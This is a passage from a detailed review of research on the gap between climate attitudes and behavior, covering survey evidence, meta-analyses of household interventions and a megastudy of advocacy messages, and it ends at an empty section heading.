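The best-known figure for willingness to pay is 69%, far higher than 37%. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share of people worldwide said they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. The survey covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. The share ranged from about 30% in Egypt to 93% in Myanmar, with 48% in the United States and 68% in Germany. It was higher in poor countries than in rich ones.

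The question did not specify who would receive the money. A respondent could say yes while imagining a tax that everybody pays, which is a very different commitment from a voluntary gift to charity.

Andre and colleagues checked the survey question against behavior in an earlier online sample of about 2,000 Americans. They asked each person to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming. People who had said they would contribute 1% of their income gave $81 (43%) more than those who had said they wouldn't, which implies that the first group gave roughly $270 and the second roughly $190. Even the second group gave away about 40% of the money, presumably because it is easier to be generous with a researcher's money than with one's own wages. The test shows that people who say yes are more generous than people who say no, but it doesn't show that 69% of the world would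 contribute 1% of their income.

The 69% may also depend on how the survey reached people. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, asked about 1,000 Germans the same question online. Willingness was about 27 points lower than in the German part of the global survey, which puts it at roughly 41%, close to the 37% that Tiede found. Gallup had interviewed the Germans in the global survey by telephone, and people may give a more generous answer to a person than on a web form. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the telephone and online figures in the United States were almost the same, at 48% and 45%. German opinion may also have changed between the two surveys.

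Answers to the same question about money differed by 27 points between two German surveys. That is hard to reconcile with what Adrien Fabre, an economist who studies attitudes to climate policy, told the climate news outlet Drilled: "Polls are rarely wrong by more than 5%." His claim may be true of simple opinions, such as whether the government should do more.

### What people believe about everyone else

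Andre and colleagues also asked people to guess what share of others in their country would contribute 1%. The average guess was 43%, but the actual share was 69%. They call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people hold a view but believe that most others do not.

Americans similarly underestimate public support for climate policy. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 people to estimate national support for four policies, including a carbon tax and a Green New Deal. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low, as did people in every state. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats.

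Sparkman and colleagues took the true levels from Yale polls with identical wording. If the wording made a policy sound too attractive, it should have raised the guesses as well. They offer three tentative explanations for the error: people assume that others agree with them, they generalize from their own area, and some follow conservative news.

Tiede and colleagues found the opposite error when they asked about rare behavior. Their participants guessed that 23% of others had donated to WWF, nearly six times the true figure.

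| What people estimated | Actual | Average guess | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who support solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| People worldwide who would contribute 1% of income | 69% | 43% | Andre and colleagues |
| Americans who support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Participants who said they would donate 1% to WWF | 37% | 34% | Tiede and colleagues |
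| Participants who did donate | 4% | 23% | Tiede and colleagues |

In a second survey, participants read a constitutional complaint, led by Greenpeace, that demanded stricter climate policies from the German government. They could join it as claimants, donate to it or do both. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, the preprint by Tiede's group, reports that people again overestimated how many others had taken part. In a third survey, participants worked through pages of an online task that earned money for WWF and guessed how many pages others had completed. They also estimated support for eight climate policies and how common various household actions were. Their estimates were too low for popular policies and common actions, and too high for unpopular policies and rarer ones.

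University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* attributes both errors to a general habit of shifting extreme values toward the middle. When people don't know a proportion, they combine what they know with a safe default. On this view, part of what researchers call pluralistic ignorance is not specific to climate.

If the default is 50%, this explanation fails for the largest errors, since moving toward 50% cannot turn 67% into 37%. A lower default works better. Suppose people give a weight of 0.3 to the truth and 0.7 to a default guess of 30%:

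guess = 0.3 × actual + 0.7 × 30%

From top to bottom of the table, this gives 45%, 42%, 41%, 32% and 22%, all within four points of the real guesses. This is only an illustration, because the numbers were chosen to fit five results from different studies. But if the default is really that low, we still need to explain why people start by assuming that so few others care or act.

### Whether correcting those beliefs changes anything

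In the global survey, each additional percentage point in the share of others a person believed would contribute was associated with a 0.46-point higher probability that the person was willing to contribute. Andre and colleagues suggested that correcting people's beliefs could have large effects. If beliefs about others drive willingness, closing a 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willingness may instead shape those beliefs, because generous people may assume that others are generous too.

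Tiede and colleagues tested the idea in their last two surveys. They told one group that 68% of people were willing to contribute 1% of their income, told another that 4% had actually donated, and gave a third group neither figure. All three groups then said whether they were willing to support WWF and had the chance to donate. Milligan reports that people who heard the 68% figure became more willing to donate, but actual donations did not obviously differ between the three groups. People who heard the 4% figure were no more willing than the third group to donate, sign petitions or discuss climate change.

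The preprint's summary and the University of Erfurt both report that correcting misperceptions did not increase donations. The summary describes a partial effect on stated willingness, while the university says that willingness to donate did not increase. If donations were as rare as in the first survey, a small effect would have been hard to detect, so the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

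*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in 11 countries underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who held pro-climate views, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had little effect. At most, it made them very slightly more willing to express their own opinion.

Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford psychologist who was not involved in Tiede's study, suggests that people may need to hear such a message repeatedly or see the norm for themselves. She also thinks visible behavior such as protesting may influence others more than private behavior such as donating. Both ideas fit the George Mason figures, in which active and inactive people differed most in what their friends did and talked about. Having a friend who volunteers probably influences people more than reading a percentage on a screen.

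Misjudging the public may matter more when politicians do it. Researchers at Oxford asked 191 people at a United Nations environment meeting what share of the world's population would say they were willing to give 1% of their income. The average guess was 37%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (2025). Sevincer and colleagues surveyed 1,599 German politicians, though staff may have answered for some of them. Their average guess was lower, at roughly 12%, which is 56 points below the German figure in the global survey.

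The 12% guess is far too low as an estimate of how many Germans would tell a pollster they would pay, but it may be too high as an estimate of how many actually would, if Tiede's 4% is any guide. A politician who expects voters to be less generous at the ballot box than in a survey is not necessarily ignorant. But voting for a tax that everyone pays is easier than giving alone, so the donation figure is not a good measure of support for climate policy either.

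### Belief, intention and behavior across many studies

Percentages like 37% and 4% measure how many people fall short, but not whether people with stronger views do more than others. Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016) examined that question in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. They measured how belief that climate change is real, or that humans cause it, correlates with what people intend, do and support.

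| Outcome | Correlation with belief in climate change |
|---|---|
| Putting the environment before the economy | .38 |
| Support for specific climate policies | .32 |
| Support for a carbon tax or emissions trading | .21 |
| Private intentions, such as saving energy | .32 |
| Private behavior | .17 |
| Public intentions, such as signing petitions | .25 |
| Public behavior | .19 |

The correlations shrink as the outcome becomes more concrete or more expensive. Belief accounts for about 10% of the differences between people in private intentions but only about 3% in private behavior. The drop from intention to behavior is smaller for public actions. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that practical limits matter less for these actions, since anyone can sign a petition but not everyone lives near a bus route.

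These figures are low partly because of what the studies measured. Belief in climate change is a very general attitude, and Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected it to predict specific acts poorly. A person can also be sure the climate is changing without being worried about it. The results varied widely between studies. The correlations for public and private behavior, .19 and .17, are so close that they give little support to Kollmuss and Agyeman's suggestion that attitudes influence political action more than household action.

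Correlations like these cannot show what would happen if someone's intentions changed. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people to a treatment and succeeded in strengthening their intentions. On average, the treated groups scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on intentions and 0.36 higher on behavior (Cohen's d). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intentions, but higher than only about 64% on behavior.

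So changing intentions does change behavior, but by about half as much, and even that may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman point out that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that failed to change intentions, and behavior still changed by 0.20. Some of the treatments must have worked in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they could act. But the experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, as one would expect if intentions matter.

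Later reviews of exercise and diet also found that behavior changed less than intentions, though the size of the gap varied. Ryan Rhodes and Leila Dickau (2012) found that an effect of 0.45 on intentions to exercise produced an effect of only 0.15 on actual exercise. A 2016 review by Máirtín McDermott and colleagues, which included healthy eating, found effects of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behavior. A campaign that makes people much more determined to act on the climate will probably change their behavior less, though it is hard to tell from studies of exercise how much less.

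### Skeptics who act more than they believe

People can also do more about climate change than their beliefs would suggest. *Bridging the Green Gap* describes a megastudy in which more than 51,000 people in 60 countries could spend time and effort on a task that generated donations for tree planting. Liberals believed in climate change more strongly than conservatives and supported climate policies more, but the two groups were equally likely to do the task. The researchers think this is mainly because conservatives did more than their beliefs would suggest, not because liberals did less.

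Planting trees is an unusually easy case because it involves no tax or regulation, and a conservative who cares about landscapes may like it whatever they think about carbon dioxide. The comparison is also between political groups, so it doesn't show that individual believers and skeptics worked equally hard. Still, the researchers also cite farmers who doubt that humans are changing the climate but have adopted practices that reduce emissions. Such farmers help explain the weak correlations that Hornsey and colleagues found. Even if every believer acted, belief would predict behavior poorly if many skeptics also acted for their own reasons.

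### Cause and honesty

George Mason University acknowledges that its comparison of active and inactive people cannot establish cause. Talking about global warming may lead people to act, but someone who donates to a climate group also starts to get its emails, meet other members and have more to talk about. Taking part in a successful campaign may give someone confidence that people can influence the government. Requests to act may also follow action, because organizations tend to ask people already on their mailing lists.

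The surveys also rely on people to describe themselves honestly and remember accurately. For example, 13% of Americans say they donated to an organization working on global warming in the past year, but no one has checked this against their financial records. Hessing's study of tax evasion showed that such self-reports can have little relation to official records. The true climate gap is smaller than it looks if people exaggerate their willingness more than their past behavior, and larger if they mostly exaggerate what they have done.

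Drilled describes some ways researchers discourage careless or flattering answers, such as telling respondents that their answers will go to the government, or mixing the climate questions with others so that respondents can't guess which answer the researchers want. Researchers also compare answers with real donations, as Andre and colleagues did, though giving away a researcher's money is a weak test of what people would do with their own.

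## Experiments on household behavior

Unlike surveys, randomized field trials don't rely on people to report their behavior honestly, and they can show what caused a change in it. For example, a utility sends a letter about saving energy to randomly chosen customers and later reads everyone's meter. If the customers who got the letter use less energy than the others, and the difference is too large to be chance, the letter caused it.

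Researchers have run trials like this since the 1970s, and several teams have combined the results. Their averages range from a modest benefit to none. Three of the teams used the same data, so much of the disagreement is about how to analyze the trials.

### What 144 estimates add up to

*Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 studies published between 1976 and 2017, with 144 estimates and 3,092,678 observations. It includes only randomized trials that took place in everyday settings and measured what people did. It excludes studies of intentions, as well as interventions that used money or regulation. The interventions helped slightly while they lasted, with an average effect of d = 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.160).

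A difference of 0.09 standard deviations is hard to picture. An easier measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who received the intervention does better than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

chance = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. With no effect the chance is 50%, and with an effect of 0.09 it is 52.5%.

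Nisa and colleagues translate the effect differently, as a "probability of benefit" of 6.6%. This figure is d/√2 without the final conversion to a probability. Taken literally, it would mean that a treated person does worse than an untreated one about 93% of the time. The team's later figure of 53% is correct.

Nearly all of the 3.1 million observations come from the 17 estimates, out of 144, that had at least 500 people in each group. These large trials had an average effect of 0.028. The 82 estimates from trials with 100 people or fewer per group averaged 0.335, about twelve times as large. Volunteers also responded more (0.279) than people who had not chosen to take part (0.040), presumably because someone who signs up for a study on saving energy already has some intention of saving it.

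Half of the interventions lasted a week or less, and longer ones did no better. Only 15 studies checked whether the effect lasted after the intervention ended. Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that it did, but 15 studies were too few to tell. The average effect at follow-up was 0.13, slightly higher than during the interventions, with a confidence interval from -0.28 (a harmful effect) to 0.42 (a beneficial one).

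### A dispute over how to weight the trials

van der Linden and Goldberg (2020), in *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change*, took the same data and got an average of about 0.2. They added no trials and removed none. The change came from the weights.

A meta-analysis of this kind assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, and gives each study a weight:

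weight = 1 / (sampling variance of the study + variance of true effects between studies)

Huge trials have much less sampling variance than small ones, so they dominate the average if the true effects hardly differ across studies. If the true effects differ a lot, their variance far exceeds the sampling variance, and every study gets almost the same weight.

Suppose a trial with 50 people per group finds an effect of 0.40, and one with 10,000 per group finds 0.03. Their sampling variances are about 0.04 and 0.0002. The weighted average effect is 0.04 if the variance between studies is 0.001, but 0.15 if that variance is 0.04.

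Nisa and colleagues estimated the variance between studies with the popular DerSimonian–Laird method, which can underestimate it when studies differ as much as these do. Four other methods gave average effects between 0.19 and 0.22. To show why this matters, van der Linden and Goldberg suppose that 20% of people would act without any intervention. A program would then have to reach 38 people to get one more to act if d = 0.09, but only 16 if d = 0.20.

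In a published reply, Nisa, Sasin and colleagues (2020) accepted that the choice of method matters and reported average effects from seven methods, ranging from 0.058 to 0.219. But when they compared small and large trials under four methods, small trials averaged about 0.33 and large ones about 0.03 under each method. Small trials tend to get published only when their results are striking, and the methods that van der Linden and Goldberg prefer give those trials more weight.

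Van der Linden and Goldberg are probably right that the DerSimonian–Laird method was a poor choice for trials this varied. They also argue that an effect of 0.2 could matter across a whole population, but the reply to this point is persuasive. A program for a whole population would resemble the large trials, in which most people never asked to take part, so we should expect an effect nearer 0.03.

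The reply is less convincing when it relies on Cohen's labels, which class any effect below 0.2 as very small. A small effect may still be worth having if the intervention costs little, and some of these interventions consist of a single letter.

### Correcting for publication bias

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 144 estimates in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* and tried to correct for selective publication. They averaged over many models of how this bias might work, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. The corrected average was zero. They calculated that the data are 63.5 times more likely if the true average is zero than if it isn't.

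One model received almost all the weight. It fits a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, then uses that line to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. When Hardaker and colleagues removed this model and a closely related one, the average effect was 0.064 and the evidence favored neither an effect nor its absence.

Whether a correction for publication bias is appropriate depends on why small trials report larger effects. It is appropriate if journals reject small trials that find little effect. But small trials may also test stronger interventions, since a researcher can visit 60 participants at home but has to send letters to 60,000. In that case, the correction would remove a real benefit of home visits along with the bias.

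Bergquist and colleagues (2023), in *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors*, suggest that large programs change behavior less than small ones. They combined 10 earlier meta-analyses, covering 430 studies, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.18 after they counted each study only once and corrected for publication bias. They equate this with a 7-percentage-point increase in the share of people who act. That is correct if half of people would act without the program, but if only a fifth would, the increase is about 5 points. In 32 results from programs with more than 9,000 participants, the increase was about 2 points.

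| Analysis | Average d | Chance that a treated person does better than an untreated one |
|---|---|---|
| Bergquist and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.31 | 59% |
| van der Linden and Goldberg | 0.19 to 0.22 | 55% to 56% |
| Bergquist and colleagues, corrected | 0.18 | 55% |
| Nisa and colleagues, all trials | 0.09 | 52.5% |
| Nisa and colleagues, large trials | 0.03 | 51% |
| Hardaker and colleagues, corrected | 0.00 | 50% |

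The estimates differ partly because Bergquist and colleagues included financial incentives and littering, which Nisa and colleagues did not. For large programs the estimates nearly agree, since a gain of 2 percentage points corresponds to an effect size of about 0.05 for most ordinary baseline rates. Matthew Goldberg, who wrote the critique of Nisa's analysis with van der Linden, is also a co-author of the Bergquist study.

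Even large trials often have too few participants to measure effects this small. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 40,100 participants to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, and fewer than half of the 17 large estimates had that many.

### Information and its rivals

Averages across all interventions hide differences between types.

| Type of intervention | Estimates | Average d (Nisa and colleagues) | After correction (Hardaker and colleagues) |
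|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges, such as moving recycling bins closer | 11 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Appeals to values | 10 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Goals, plans and commitments | 38 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Social comparison | 32 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Information | 53 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The types of intervention with the largest effects also had the fewest participants. The nudge trials had 795 in total, and the information trials had about 2.35 million. It is therefore hard to tell from this table whether nudges work better than information or only appear to because the studies were small.

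Other reviews also find that information does little to change behavior. Bergquist and colleagues ranked education and feedback last. Albarracin and colleagues rank knowledge lowest and habits highest among the personal factors that a program might try to change. In Scientific American's *What Makes People Act on Climate Change, according to Behavioral Science*, Magnus Bergquist compares climate action to drinking and exercise, where most people know what they should do but knowing doesn't make them do it.

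Nisa and colleagues complain that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's proposals for changing household demand, in one of its reports, still rely mainly on information. They accept that information may help people who already want to act and need to know how. That would explain why it does so little on its own, since most people who get a leaflet aren't looking for instructions.

### Comparing households with their neighbors

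A home energy report is a letter that compares a household's energy use with that of similar homes nearby. People learn the descriptive norm from it, and the comparison is hard to dismiss because it uses data from their own meter. A family that thought its bill was normal may find that most of its neighbors use less energy. The comparison could backfire with a family that learns it already uses less than its neighbors, and Nisa and colleagues list this among the unknown side effects.

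Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers studied a program of this kind after it stopped at two years. Nisa and colleagues report that the savings continued but shrank by 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, between half and three-quarters would remain after three years. In a study of water use by Paul Ferraro and colleagues, households that received a single comparison were still using 1.3% less water over two years later.

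These cases suggest that Nisa's average at follow-up is too pessimistic for social comparison. Hoppen, Cuno and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison*, found the same on a larger scale. In 20 trials on climate-related behavior, comparison had an effect of 0.12 against no intervention. In the six trials with a later follow-up, the effect was 0.10 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). They also report 0.06 for what seem to be the same six trials. Both figures are above zero.

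It is less clear how well social comparison works relative to other methods. Bergquist and colleagues rank it among the two most effective types, while Nisa and colleagues estimate its effect size at only 0.08. Trial size probably explains part of this disagreement. In Nisa's data, the average effect was 0.387 in small trials of social comparison and 0.036 in the rest. Most of the trials that Hoppen and colleagues reviewed also combined comparison with something else, usually feedback on a person's own behavior. In eight trials that tested adding comparison to a package of other techniques, it made no clear difference.

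### Changing what happens when people do nothing

A default is the option people get if they make no choice. For example, a utility could put all its customers on a renewable tariff and let them switch to an ordinary one on request. Someone who cares about the climate but never gets round to changing tariff would then have green electricity, and so would someone who has never thought about it.

Defaults bypass the attitude-behavior gap without changing anyone's attitude. In the Campbell paradigm, they reduce the behavior's difficulty almost to zero, so a default's success is weak evidence of how much people care.

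Nisa and colleagues recommend default tariffs but found no randomized trial on renewable energy that met their criteria. The nudges they found were changes such as smaller plates or a warmer default setting on an air conditioner. They also cite an experiment by Verena Kurz in which a restaurant used a new layout for three months. Meat consumption was still 4% lower in the three months after the restaurant restored the old layout, perhaps because regular customers had got used to ordering something else.

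The wider evidence on nudges is disputed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) reanalyzed a large review of nudges on many subjects and found that no average effect remained after a correction for publication bias like Hardaker's. For the climate trials alone, Hardaker and colleagues still find an average effect of 0.17, but the data favor a real effect over none by less than two to one. An average may also be the wrong measure, because it combines interventions as different as moving a salad bar and enrolling a million customers in a tariff.

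### Paying people

Financial incentives change the cost of a behavior, so they can change the behavior of people who are indifferent to the climate. Bergquist and colleagues rank financial incentives and social comparison as the most effective types of intervention. Among the social and structural methods reviewed by Albarracin and colleagues, only making a behavior easier to access worked better than financial incentives, and legal sanctions worked worst.

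But a subsidy helps only people who notice and claim it. Nisa and colleagues cite home insulation programs that offered similar amounts of money but were less effective at getting people to act if they required an energy audit first. An audit is presumably a small burden compared with the price of insulation, but households have to complete it before they receive any money. Paul Stern and colleagues found that participation could differ by a factor of ten between programs with the same type and size of incentive, depending on how the organizers presented and promoted them. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because towns with good marketing may differ in other ways, though a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss.

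Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, argues from such cases that testing persuasion on its own misses its main use. A letter about insulation may do nothing for a family that can't afford any, but it may help a great deal once the family becomes eligible for a grant. Nisa and colleagues largely agree, and suggest that persuasion works better once money has gotten people's attention. Because they had excluded financial incentives, few of the trials they collected could test this.

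### Planning when and where to act

An implementation intention is a plan for people who already intend to act, unlike incentives and defaults, which can work even on people who don't. It takes the form "when X happens, I will do Y", such as "when I finish dinner on Sunday, I will put the newspapers by the front door." The plan ties the act to an event that will happen anyway, so the person doesn't have to remember it or decide again.

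A 2025 meta-analysis on sustainable behavior pooled 31 results from 10,466 people and found that making a plan had an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations, or 0.47 in experiments alone. The experimental figure is the better guide because people who make plans on their own are probably more motivated to begin with. An effect of 0.47 means that a person with a plan does better than a person without one about 63% of the time, which would make planning one of the strongest methods in this literature.

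Nisa and colleagues are less encouraging about plans. They group them with goals and commitments, report an effect size of 0.25 for the group, and warn that these studies mostly used volunteers. A commitment study has to exclude anyone who won't commit. The correction by Hardaker and colleagues reduces the estimate for the whole group to zero. But when they drop the models that treat larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias, the estimate rises to 0.27, and the data favor a real effect by more than 30 to one.

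The two results can't both be right. A very large trial of planning could show which one is, but more analysis of the same small trials probably won't. Plans should narrow the gap most among people who intend to act but then forget or put it off, and they won't help people who never meant to recycle.

### Which behaviors change

In Nisa's data, recycling was the easiest behavior to change, with an average effect of 0.46. Meat eating and food waste came next, at 0.24 and 0.23, though these two averages come from only 11 estimates in total. The average effect was 0.09 for energy use, 0.05 for water use, and about 0.04 for both driving and buying efficient appliances. The confidence interval for appliances included zero.

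This order is roughly what the low-cost hypothesis predicts, since sorting paper is less trouble than giving up a car. Bergquist and colleagues found a similar order, with littering the easiest to change and transport the hardest. But researchers have run very large trials only on energy, water and transport, so these behaviors may seem hard to change partly because the evidence on them is better. The problem is most extreme for recycling, where Hardaker and colleagues put the corrected effect at 0.02, or at 0.44 without the models based on study size.

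Easy changes also tend to save less carbon. Goldberg says transport is much harder to change but has "a really high impact", so even a small shift can do more than a large rise in recycling.

Stern objected that Nisa's trials mostly covered daily habits and neglected one-time decisions such as buying a car or insulating a house, which may matter more. In *Reply to ‘A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action’*, Nisa's team cites estimates that eating fewer animal products would cut a person's footprint by 22%, compared with 9% for buying a fuel-efficient car. They also point to the interventions' near-zero effect on appliance purchases, which are also one-time decisions. However, the car is a favorable example for their argument, and the comparison doesn't address insulation.

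The same argument underlies a large gap between estimates of what programs can achieve. In 2009 Thomas Dietz and colleagues estimated that the most effective programs could achieve 80% of the possible change in purchases of efficient appliances. Nisa and colleagues compared this with their own figure of 2.5%. The comparison overstates the conflict, because 2.5% is another value of d/√2, while Dietz's figure is a share of purchases. Dietz and colleagues also included financial incentives and relied partly on studies without random assignment. Their figure is still very hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.04, unless the financial incentives account for nearly all of the change.

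Nisa and colleagues took most of their evidence on transport, meat and food waste from health research, in trials that aimed to get people to walk more or eat more vegetables. Such trials can show whether behavior can change, but not whether concern about the climate would change it.

### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

A household that starts recycling might go on to eat less meat, or it might feel that it has done its share and do less elsewhere. Psychologists call the first effect positive spillover and the second negative spillover. Positive spillover could occur because people want to be consistent or because they start to see themselves as environmentally friendly. The usual explanation for negative spillover is moral licensing, in which people use a good deed as an excuse for a later indulgence, but several studies have questioned whether licensing replicates.

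*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) combined 38 studies with 26,613 participants. The studies covered interventions that had changed one behavior, or had reminded people of something they had already done, and measured the effect on other behavior. Intentions to do other green things rose slightly, with an effect size of 0.15, though the evidence was too weak to rule out zero. The effect on actual behavior was 0.01. An earlier meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues found similar effects of 0.17 on intentions and −0.03 on behavior.

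Encouraging people to recycle therefore seems to have little effect on their other habits on average, though an average near zero could hide positive and negative effects that cancel out. Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillover was more likely when an intervention gave people a reason and a choice and appealed to what is right, and less likely when it used financial incentives. A cash bonus for cycling gives people little reason to think about eating less meat. This is a problem for program designers, because incentives are among the best ways to change the behavior they pay for.

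Geiger and colleagues did not examine support for policy, which matters more for an issue like AI, where households can do little on their own. Critics of nudging worry that an easy private remedy will make a costly public one look unnecessary. Moral licensing could cause this, but so could overestimating what the private remedy achieves. A voter who believes that green defaults will take care of emissions has less reason to accept a carbon tax. If overestimation is the cause, telling voters how little the defaults achieve should restore their support. Positive spillover could instead increase support, if people who cycle to work start to see themselves as people who vote for cycle lanes.

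Hardaker and colleagues conclude that climate policy should rely more on incentives and on removing structural obstacles than on persuasion alone. That advice doesn't depend on crowding-out. If persuasion achieves almost nothing at scale, the money and attention spent on it are mostly wasted, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the carbon tax.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested how 11 interventions proposed by experts affected policy support and private effort among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6%, more than any other intervention. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs about it by 2.3%. None of the 11 increased the work that people put into a task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it, perhaps because the intervention had already used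 up participants' time and patience. Agreeing with a policy in a survey takes much less effort than the planting task did, so the gain in policy support may reflect only a change in what people say.

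## Experiments on political action

Most experiments on climate behavior have tested ways to change how people use energy, travel or eat. Researchers know much less about what gets people to write to a legislator, sign a petition or give money to a campaign.

The most detailed evidence comes from a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many interventions on the same outcomes in the same population. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 climate messages or to a control group, then offered everyone several ways to act. Some of these were only promises, but participants could also actually write to a government representative and give some or all of a $10 bonus to an environmental organization.

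### What the 17 messages changed

Goldwert and colleagues invited other scientists to propose messages and chose 16 with the help of an advisory board. A 17th message, which had done well in the earlier megastudy in 63 countries, asked participants to write to a child they knew and describe what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. Each message took about five minutes, and the control group watched a video about tying knots.

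The researchers averaged most of the results into three scores. Public advocacy combines newsletter sign-ups and video sharing with commitments to march and to talk about the climate. Political advocacy combines signing a petition and writing to a representative with commitments to support climate-friendly candidates and campaigns. Financial advocacy combines the donation with a commitment to leave any bank that funds fossil fuels.

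Goldwert and Vlasceanu report the letters separately, as odds ratios, in the megastudy's supplementary materials. The last column of this table converts those ratios into percentages. The other columns show the change in each score, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that is significant at the 5% level, before any correction for testing many messages.

| Message | Public advocacy | Political advocacy | Financial advocacy | Wrote to a representative |
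|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | +10* | +6* | +6* | 43% |
| Purity of American nature | +8* | +5* | +6* | 43% |
| Correcting beliefs about climate risks | +7* | +5* | +4* | 43% |
| Patriotism | +5* | +4* | +3* | 47%* |
| Letter to a child | +3* | +1 | +6* | 37%* |
| Shared guilt for past emissions | +2 | 0 | +2 | 38%* |
| Control group | | | | 41% |

The collective efficacy message worked like a short quiz. Participants answered whether sharing a video, donating or marching can help fight climate change, and saw "You are right!" or "Wrong!" They also read that the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had helped get climate policies into law. Then they were asked to remember or imagine making friends through climate action, and read that acting would make them happier. The purity message described national parks as sacred places that pollution was defiling.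 The two messages did about equally well on political and financial advocacy.

Two approaches that campaigners often use had no clear effect on any of the three scores. One stressed side benefits of climate action, such as jobs and better health, and the other stressed Americans' shared guilt for past emissions.

A 10-point rise in public advocacy is a rise in an average that consists partly of promises, so it does not mean that 10% more people went on a march. People in this survey made promises readily. Goldwert and colleagues count 65% of the control group as committing to attend climate marches, but the average answer was only 38 on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"), so the 65% probably includes many lukewarm answers. Only 22% of the same group said they had signed up for a newsletter, which takes a few seconds.

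The collective efficacy message may also have had an unfair advantage because it described sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching as effective, and the survey then asked participants to do those same things. Some may simply have followed the message's suggestion. Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that several of the best messages drew attention to collective action, and suggest that later experiments vary that emphasis separately from the rest of the content.

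### Letters and donations

The patriotic message, which presented protecting the environment as a way to preserve the American way of life, produced the most letters, although a different message raised the overall political score the most. The patriotic message's odds ratio was 1.27, equivalent to an increase in the share of people writing from 41% to about 47%. This effect would survive even a strict correction for testing 17 messages at once.

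The collective efficacy message had no clear effect on how many people wrote, but it seems to have made what they wrote more supportive of climate action. In the control group, about 34% wrote in support and 8% wrote something neutral or dismissive, compared with about 38% and 5% of those who received the message.

Writing to a child made people slightly less likely to write to a representative (37% instead of 41%), although it raised their commitment to support climate-friendly candidates by 5 points and to join a political campaign by 7. Participants had just written one letter and may not have wanted to write another. Two other messages also reduced letter writing, to about 38%. None of the three decreases would be statistically significant after the strict correction, but the result for writing to a child shows how researchers could recommend the wrong message if they measured only commitments.

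Everyone acted less as they tired. People were about 9 percentage points less likely to act on an opportunity if it came eighth than if it came first, and the drop was steeper for letters and donations than for easier tasks. An organization that wants its supporters to write to Congress should probably ask for that before it asks them to share a video.

The purity message increased donations the most, by about 70 cents over the control group's average of about $4.80 out of $10. However, the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 randomly chosen participants, and told people so in advance. With more than 31,000 participants, each $10 decision was worth about three cents on average. Participants did not know how many others were taking part, but they could tell that their choice might not be carried out.

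### Why 41% wrote a letter when 8% say they have

In the George Mason and Yale surveys, 8% of Americans said they had contacted an official about global warming in the past year. Comparing this with the 41% in the control group does not show that five times as many people would write if somebody asked them.

But the two figures measure different things. In the megastudy, a "letter" was any typed opinion about climate change of at least ten characters, even "It's a hoax." The researchers used the participant's ZIP code to find the right representative and forwarded the text, without a name unless the participant had included one. Participants were already at a keyboard, and the researchers were paying them to take part. People in the national surveys had to think of writing, find out whom to write to and do it in their own time. People who do online tasks for money are also probably more willing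 than most to fill in one more text box.

The 41% is even higher than the 28% of respondents in those surveys who said they would contact an official if someone they liked and respected asked. People do not usually do more than they say they would, so the task must have been easier than the one those respondents had in mind.

The best message added 6 percentage points to a baseline of 41%, and much of that baseline probably came from people being asked and the task taking little effort. If so, an organization would gain more by making letters easy to send than by perfecting its arguments. But a legislator may give little weight to an anonymous sentence that arrives in a batch of thousands.

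### Democrats and Republicans

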